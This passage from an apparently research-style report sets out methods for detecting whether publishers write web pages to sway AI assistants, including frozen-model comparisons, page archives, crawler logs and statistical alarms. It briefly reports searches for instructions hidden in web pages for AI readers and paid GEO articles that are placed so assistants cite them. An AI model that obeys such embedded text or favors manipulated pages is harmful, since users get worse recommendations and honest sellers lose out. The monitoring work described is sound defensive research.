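Placebo outcomes can help distinguish the use of writing tools from writing for AI readers. If AI readers don't reward a word that the tools overuse, such as "delve", a rise in that word is a sign of tool use. The best evidence of writing for AI readers would be a feature that AI readers reward but people don't, and that writing tools don't add unless asked. There may not be many such features, but researchers could look for them by showing people and models the same pairs of pages, as in the product experiment.

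An update test checks whether publishers change their pages after an AI reader's preferences change. For example, it could check whether publishers drop self-ranking lists now that AI Overviews cite those lists less often.

This test works only if the update changes something that publishers can notice. According to Żatuchin, Wu and colleagues found that 79% to 84% of the preference rules they learned for Gemini, GPT and Claude were common to all three, so many preferences may also survive an update. A company may also update its chatbot and its writing tool at the same time. In Pagan and colleagues' test, cover letters by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 points above average and those by the newer GPT-5-mini scored 0.12 below, though the order reversed when evaluators also saw the CV. A tool update could therefore change how well pages do with AI readers without any decision by their authors. Comparing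 writers who use different companies' tools would help separate these effects.

### The frozen-reader test

Placebo and update tests require some knowledge of which features AI readers reward. A frozen-reader test avoids this by using an AI reader as the measuring instrument:

1. Save a copy of a language model, along with its instructions and settings. A model that researchers can download is best, because a company may change or withdraw one that it hosts.
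2. Collect pages from before AI readers mattered and recent pages of the same kind on the same topics. Remove dates and templates.
3. Have the model rate all the pages several times in random order, for example on how strongly it would recommend each product.
4. Have people answer the same question about the same pages without knowing how old they are.
5. Compare how much the two sets of scores have risen.

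Using the same model throughout rules out the possibility that scores rose because the model changed. If pages simply got better, both the model's and the people's scores should rise. If publishers adapted to AI readers, the model's scores should rise faster. Because models and people may use a rating scale differently, the comparison divides each rise by the standard deviation of that reader's scores for the old pages:

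gap = model's rise / model's standard deviation − people's rise / people's standard deviation

The example below uses invented scores for 200 old pages and 200 new ones. The middle column shows scores for the old pages after a writing tool has improved them, with no mention of AI readers.

| | Old pages | Old pages after an ordinary AI rewrite | New pages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
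| Model's average score | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| People's average score | 5.5 | 5.65 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

The model's scores rise by 0.9 standard deviations from the old pages to the new ones, and the people's scores rise by 0.2, a gap of 0.7. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, the margin of error is about 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

AI-assisted writing could still explain much of the 0.7 gap. An ordinary AI rewrite raises the model's score by 0.6 standard deviations and the people's by 0.1, which widens the gap by 0.5. If writers had used AI this way on every new page, only 0.2 of the gap would remain unexplained, compared with 0.5 if they had used it on 40% of the pages. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of how many pages are AI-assisted, and on whether the rewriting prompt resembles what real writers ask for.

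Real data show that the control matters. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated AI and human stories largely equal in quality, while a language model strongly favored the AI stories. The admissions study applied one automated scoring procedure to essays from all six years, which is close to a frozen-reader test. Scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly for grammar, style and clarity, although the applicants were writing for people.

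The human ratings in the test have their own bias. Admissions officers gave lower scores to essays they believed were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the automated quality scores. If people come to dislike AI style, the gap will grow without anyone writing for AI readers. This bias may depend on the readers. In a randomized trial, reviewers' decisions didn't depend on whether an abstract had started out as AI-generated or human-written (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *Accepted with Minor Revisions*). Researchers could also ask raters to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each page, then check whether the gap remains for pages they think a person wrote.

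Models may also be poor at noticing when pages get worse. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that they overrated weak papers the most. If bad pages became more common on the web, people's scores could fall while the model's barely moved, which would look like adaptation. Researchers could avoid the rating scale by asking for a choice between an old page and a new one, but they would have to show each pair in both orders because order can affect the choice. In the data that Żatuchin reanalyzed, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%.

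An archived model's training data also contains nothing about products released later, so the model may give pages about them lower scores. Its preferences may differ from those of the AI readers that publishers now write for. Using several archived models would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

### What the tests can and cannot separate

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

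| Explanation | More change where AI readers are common? | Content follows an AI reader's new preferences? | Frozen-reader gap | Most useful extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for AI readers | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Larger than an ordinary AI rewrite produces | Features that AI readers reward, people don't, and tools don't add |
| AI as a writing tool | Only if those sites also use AI tools more | Only if the tools change too | About what an ordinary AI rewrite produces | Separate data on tool use, and placebo words |
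| Search engine optimization | Only if those sites also depend on search | Only if search rankings change too | Probably small | Features that only search engines reward |
| New topics | No | No | Small if topics match | Old and new pages on the same subject |
| Platform templates | No | Only if the software company responds | Small without the template | The same change on all sites that use the software |
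| New crawler or detector | No | No | None if the samples are comparable | Pages that haven't changed |
| Selection without intent | Yes | Yes, as pages are replaced | Can be just as large | Archived copies of the same pages |

Good archives should make it fairly easy to rule out new topics and measurement changes. Two other explanations will often be impossible to distinguish from writing for AI readers. The first is using an AI tool to save time, which may produce the same page as using it because the result does well with chatbots. The second is SEO, when conventional and AI search reward the same feature and the publisher hasn't explained the decision. For new pages, the same is true of copying whatever already ranks well.

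### Does intent matter?

If an assistant recommends a worse product because a language model wrote its description, the buyer is badly served and the seller of the better product loses a sale, whether the other seller planned this or just wanted help with the wording. A developer who tests an assistant should therefore include both pages written to influence assistants and pages whose sellers only wanted help with the wording.

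Intent matters more for predicting how writers will respond to a fix for the bias. In the résumé experiment, telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining their choices with those of smaller models, cut the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. Applicants who use AI only to save time have no reason to change what they do in response. Those who are trying to influence the screening model would look for another way to do it, so the benefit might not last.

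Intent also matters for penalties, because a shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a product listing isn't attempting the kind of manipulation that Google's spam policies target. A frozen-reader test can show that pages have become more appealing to AI readers than to people, but it would be unfair to penalize a particular seller on that evidence.

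## Monitoring that would catch a shift early

Most of the tests so far depend on old records. A researcher can't tell whether hotel pages changed after May 2024 without copies from before then, or compare sites with many and few AI readers without records of who was reading at the time. Nobody can collect either record afterward, so a monitoring system should start saving both now, even before anyone has decided which features to track.

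| Part | What it records | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Page panel | Monthly copies of the same few thousand pages, plus a fresh sample each year | A university, web archive or national library |
| Reader logs | Which programs fetch each page, and how many people AI systems send there | Site owners, network providers, the SEC |
| Citation logs | Which pages an AI system retrieves and cites | AI and search companies |
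| Test questions | Answers and cited pages for a fixed list of questions | Any independent research group |
| Test purchases | What GEO vendors write and where they publish it | Consumer groups and regulators |
| Withheld markers | Features that publishers don't know anyone is tracking | Whoever runs the panel |

### Copies of the same pages

Common Crawl releases a free snapshot of the web almost every month, but the set of pages changes between snapshots. The June 2026 snapshot has 2.10 billion pages, and 479 million of the addresses (23%) had never been in an earlier one, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Common Crawl's announcements also show that the total fell from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 to 1.97 billion in March 2026. A raw count of pages with some marker could therefore drop by about a quarter without any publisher changing anything.

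Using only the pages that appear in two snapshots would exaggerate how fast the web is changing. The crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely do (Common Crawl, 2026), so pages that turn up twice are more changeable than average. The crawler also used to cut files off at 1 MiB, or about a million characters, and raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. A question-and-answer block at the bottom of a very long page could therefore look as if it had been added that month.

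The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved dated copies of web pages since 1996, so it is better for following one page over time, but its coverage is incomplete. The Internet Archive cites a Pew study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and its own analysis found that it had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in that study.

The gaps in the archive are also growing, because news publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. More than 340 local news sites now restrict its crawlers, according to a Nieman Journalism Lab count cited in heise online's *Fighting AI training*. The digital rights group EFF reports that the New York Times uses technical measures beyond robots.txt. Publishers that block the archive over AI probably also treat AI readers differently than other publishers do, so the missing pages are not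 a random sample.

Neither archive guarantees a monthly copy of a given list of pages, and that is the main gap in 2026. *Is Misinformation More Open?* shows how to copy a list of sites regularly on a small scale. The study saved the robots.txt files and web pages of a list of news and misinformation sites every four months from September 2023 to May 2025. It tried each site three times per round and requested the homepage along with robots.txt to distinguish a missing file from a dead site.

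A panel for studying adaptation could work the same way. It would save a copy of each page's full code every month so that later researchers can measure features nobody thinks of today. Fetching each page under both a browser's name and an AI crawler's would also catch cloaking. But a fixed panel can't show changes that arrive with new publishers, and new accounts brought much of the rise in listicles on Bilibili. The panel therefore needs a fresh random sample every year, analyzed separately.

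### Logs of who reads what

Research can lose years of data when a record breaks off, as happened with the SEC's download logs. The SEC began publishing them after researchers filed a freedom of information request in 2013, according to the University of Notre Dame. The first set runs from January 2003 to June 2017. A second set, released later, starts on May 19, 2020 and, as of March 2026, ran to June 2025. The logs for the nearly three years in between are "no longer available", according to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015).

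The second set also has fewer fields, partly because freedom of information law protects some of the data. The most important missing field is the visitor's internet address, which Cao and colleagues needed to identify machines. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* also identifies machines by address. It counts each address's requests across all of EDGAR, because a heavy downloader could look like a light one in a sample of only a few companies. The newer logs show how often visitors downloaded a report, but not how many of those visitors were machines.

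Because of this gap, Cao and colleagues had to end their download data in 2016 and used information on investors instead in their BERT test. Researchers who want to repeat the study for ChatGPT have the same problem. The SEC could fix much of this without revealing anyone's address by also publishing, for each report, the number of downloads from addresses that exceeded Cao and colleagues' limit of 50 companies that day.

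Ordinary websites also have logs, but often only for a short time. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) followed tens of thousands of pages on Glasp, a site of YouTube summaries, for four weeks. Glasp's network provider, Cloudflare, keeps request data for only about a week. Watanabe and Nakayashiki collected the data for the first three days late, in a single run, and it shows a little under half as many daily visits from AI assistants as the data for later days. They can't tell whether there were fewer visits or some of the data had already disappeared.

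Their results also show why the logs should separate AI programs by purpose. Some programs collect training data, others build search indexes, and others fetch a page because a user has just asked a question. Of the pages that ChatGPT fetched for users, 57.8% had not been visited by either Google's or Bing's crawler in the previous four weeks. An observer who used search crawler visits to measure AI readership would have missed ChatGPT's visits to those pages.

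Fetches aren't a good substitute for human visits either. Pages with an article received about 2.4 times as many human visits from AI assistants as pages without one, but ChatGPT's repeat fetches differed much less between the two groups, so a monitor that recorded only fetches would miss the difference in visits. The articles may not have caused the extra visits, because Glasp had mostly written them for pages that were already in demand.

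Companies own the logs that cover many sites. Cloudflare publishes ratios of crawling to referrals for each AI company, but no detail on individual pages. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, used its private logs to find that 97% of llms.txt files get no requests, and that named AI tools made only 19.5% of the requests that the rest received (Linehan, 2026, *We Analyzed 137K Sites*). Ahrefs' customers probably care more about search than most site owners do, so these figures may not apply to the whole web.

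The most useful logs belong to the AI companies, which can record the pages their systems retrieve and cite for every answer. No major AI company is known to publish regular statistics from these logs. A monthly table would be enough if it showed the share of citations going to each type of page, such as ranked lists, news articles and company websites. It should also cover pages that were retrieved but not cited, because an edit can make a page more likely to be retrieved but less likely to be cited, or the reverse. The table wouldn't need to include users' questions.

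### Test questions, test purchases and secret markers

Outsiders can partly replace the missing citation logs by regularly asking AI assistants the same questions. Tang and colleagues questioned their nine assistants with a tool called GEOProbe, which usually asked each question three times and recorded the pages each answer cited.

A standing version would repeat the questions every week or month. It should save the cited pages the same day, before anyone edits or deletes them. The leading brands that serve as controls also need to be chosen in advance. Tang and colleagues did this for their second set of questions, but for the first set they chose four of the nine controls after seeing which brands appeared most often in the answers.

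Access is harder to arrange. Tang and colleagues worked from the United States and couldn't test ByteDance's Doubao, which blocks visitors from outside mainland China. Another assistant's usage limits cut short some of their runs. They also reached four of the assistants through developer interfaces, which may give different answers than ordinary users see. A change in the answers could come from new pages or an updated assistant, so the monitor should also give the pages to a saved model that never changes.

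Test purchases show what vendors are doing now. Every quarter, a monitor could order articles about a fictitious company, as Tang and colleagues did, from ten vendors and record what the vendors write, where they publish it and how soon AI assistants cite it. The purchased articles would also measure a detector's recall more realistically than laboratory rewrites do. Buying one month of service from each vendor every quarter would cost roughly $5,600 a year at the cheapest Chinese vendors' price of about $140 a month.

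Buying articles puts false information on the web and pays the vendors. A responsible buyer would invent a product that nobody could order or be harmed by, ask for the articles to be removed afterward, and publish what happened.

The monitor should also keep some of its markers secret, since words like "delve" declined soon after they were publicized. It could publish half its list and withhold the rest. If the published markers then fell while the secret ones kept rising, publishers would probably be avoiding the listed markers rather than have stopped optimizing for AI readers.

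If a monitor keeps its list of markers secret and reveals it later, readers can't tell whether it picked the ones that happened to rise. Watanabe and Nakayashiki admit to a similar weakness, since they fixed their analysis plan in advance in a private company record that outsiders can't verify. A monitor can avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the secret list. The code doesn't reveal the list, but when the monitor releases the list, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed it.

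### How many pages to check

Suppose 8% of pages have some feature and the monitor wants to notice a rise to 10%. With separate random samples for the two periods, the number of pages needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Here, n is 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 pages per period. Detecting a rise to 9% would take about 12,200, because halving the change roughly quadruples the sample.

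Following the same pages over time can greatly reduce the number of pages needed. Suppose 3% of pages gain the feature between the two periods and 1% lose it, for a net rise of 2 points. The other 96% don't change and add no noise to the comparison, so a panel of about 780 pages is enough to detect the rise.

Pages from the same website tend to resemble each other, which increases the number of pages needed. With ten pages per site and a correlation of 0.3 between pages on the same site, the separate samples would need 3.7 times as many pages (1 + 9 × 0.3), or almost 12,000 per period. A monitor should therefore sample one or two pages from each of many sites rather than many pages from a few.

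### An alarm that adds up small rises

Comparing only two periods wastes information if the monitor collects data every month. A small but lasting rise may never stand out in any single month, although several slightly high months in a row are unlikely to be chance. The running-sum method, known as CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ0 − k)

- x_t is the share of pages with the feature in month t.
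- μ0 (mu-zero) is the normal share.
- k is an allowance for noise, usually half the smallest rise worth catching.
- S_t is the running sum, which starts at zero and can't fall below it.

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The invented series below has a normal share of 8%, an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 3. The true share rises to 10% in month 5.

| Month | Observed share x_t | x_t − 8 − 1 | Running sum S_t |
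|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.1% | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8.6% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.4% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 10.8% | 1.8 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The slightly high share in month 3 has no lasting effect because the next month cancels it. From month 5 the excesses accumulate, and the alarm goes off in the third month of the rise.

A lower threshold catches a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The averages below assume a new random sample of about 740 pages each month, which gives the observed share a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

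| Threshold h | Months between false alarms | Months to catch a rise to 10% | Months to catch a rise to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 260 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 3.7 | 17 |

A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a single month exceeds 11% would give a false alarm about every 740 months and take 6.3 months on average to catch a rise to 10%. The running sum with a threshold of 3 gives fewer false alarms and catches the rise sooner on average.

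A real monitor would track many features, so it would have false alarms more often than the one every 260 months for a single series. With 50 independent series and a threshold of 2, it would have one about every five months. Raising the threshold to 3 lengthens that interval to over three years and delays detection of a rise to 10% by only a month.

The method needs a stable baseline, μ0. If the monitor recalculates μ0 every year, a rise of half a percentage point a year will rarely set off the alarm, even if it continues for a decade. The monitor should therefore set μ0 once, from the earliest reliable data, or replace it with a projected trend if the feature was already becoming more common. An alarm doesn't show why the share rose, so the monitor should also run the same calculation on placebo outcomes.

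### What companies and regulators already do

Google's scan for instructions embedded in web pages may be the closest thing to a standing monitor, since Google has run it on several Common Crawl snapshots. The scan searches for typical phrases, then Gemini judges the purpose of each match and people review the results. It covers little social media because Common Crawl skips pages behind logins, but Google says it is preparing a separate study of social media. Google also found an elaborate promotional instruction that an SEO program had apparently generated. If such a program became popular, thousands of sites could change within weeks, and a monitor would easily detect that jump.

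Common Crawl's July 2026 collection of llms.txt files could be a baseline for another monitor, but someone would have to request the files from the same hosts again because, as Common Crawl notes, a single crawl can't show whether anything is growing. Common Crawl also offers website owners a free guide to staying visible to AI systems, so it may slightly influence the behavior its archive records.

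Chinese law already requires advertising to be recognizable as advertising, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabeled online posts that promote products. After the March 2026 consumer-rights broadcast, China's internet regulator launched a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. The bulletin on malicious GEO marketing came out in the campaign's second phase. Tang and colleagues note that these actions target individual vendors and articles without describing the operations behind them. The campaign would be easier to evaluate if the regulator had bought articles from the same vendors before and after it.

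The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to give vetted researchers access to unpublished data for studying "systemic risks". Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. They would also have to argue that hidden marketing in AI answers is a systemic risk, for instance to public health or consumer protection. That seems feasible for dietary supplements or private hospitals but harder for bicycles. A chatbot has no such duty unless the European Commission has designated it as one of the covered services.

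### Cost, privacy and false accusations

A monitor doesn't need to scan the whole web, which would be expensive. Khodayari and colleagues needed about four weeks and 50 parallel workers to search half of one snapshot for hidden instructions. By contrast, Common Crawl located all of its llms.txt files with a single query that cost about $0.30, and 3,200 pages of the average size in the June 2026 snapshot take up only about 0.6 gigabytes. Most of the budget would go to people's time, since reading 500 pages at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. Funding that work for ten years is probably harder than paying for the computers, because researchers usually get grants for new findings and a monitor may find no change for years.

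Reader logs raise harder privacy questions because they can reveal what people and companies are interested in. In its older logs, the SEC replaced the last part of each internet address with a code that always stood for the same number. Cao and colleagues could still match the busiest addresses to particular hedge funds, so the code protected large investors poorly. Publishing only totals for each page is safer, especially without very small counts.

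Glasp keeps its page and request counts private, and Watanabe and Nakayashiki acknowledge that this makes it harder for readers to judge how precise their results are. Letting an independent researcher check the full logs under a confidentiality agreement would be a reasonable compromise.

Publishers will also learn what the monitor looks for, and some will change their tactics. Keeping the markers secret delays this but doesn't prevent it, because vendors can experiment to see which pages get flagged. The best response is to make regular test purchases from vendors, which would show new tactics soon after they go on sale. The monitor could then search its archive for earlier examples, which is another reason to save whole pages rather than counts of today's markers.

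The strongest objection to monitoring is that it could wrongly accuse honest sites. Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search of Common Crawl matched pages on 999 hosts, but only 285 of these had a real embedded instruction, so publishing the unchecked matches would have wrongly accused 714 hosts. Common Crawl's search for gambling content in llms.txt files also produced false matches, because the word "slot" matched appointment slots, a football manager and a Danish castle. Correcting such mistakes cut the share of flagged files from 2.02% to 0.96%.

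A monitor can avoid most of this harm by reporting figures only for groups of sites, such as the share of travel pages with a certain feature. Detecting a shift doesn't require naming anyone, and false positives matter less for a trend if their rate stays constant. If researchers want to name a site, they should first read its pages themselves and give the owner a chance to explain.

A regulator can't rely on totals to punish someone. A page's style is also weak evidence against its owner, so an investigator would do better with a test purchase, a contract or a vendor's invoices.
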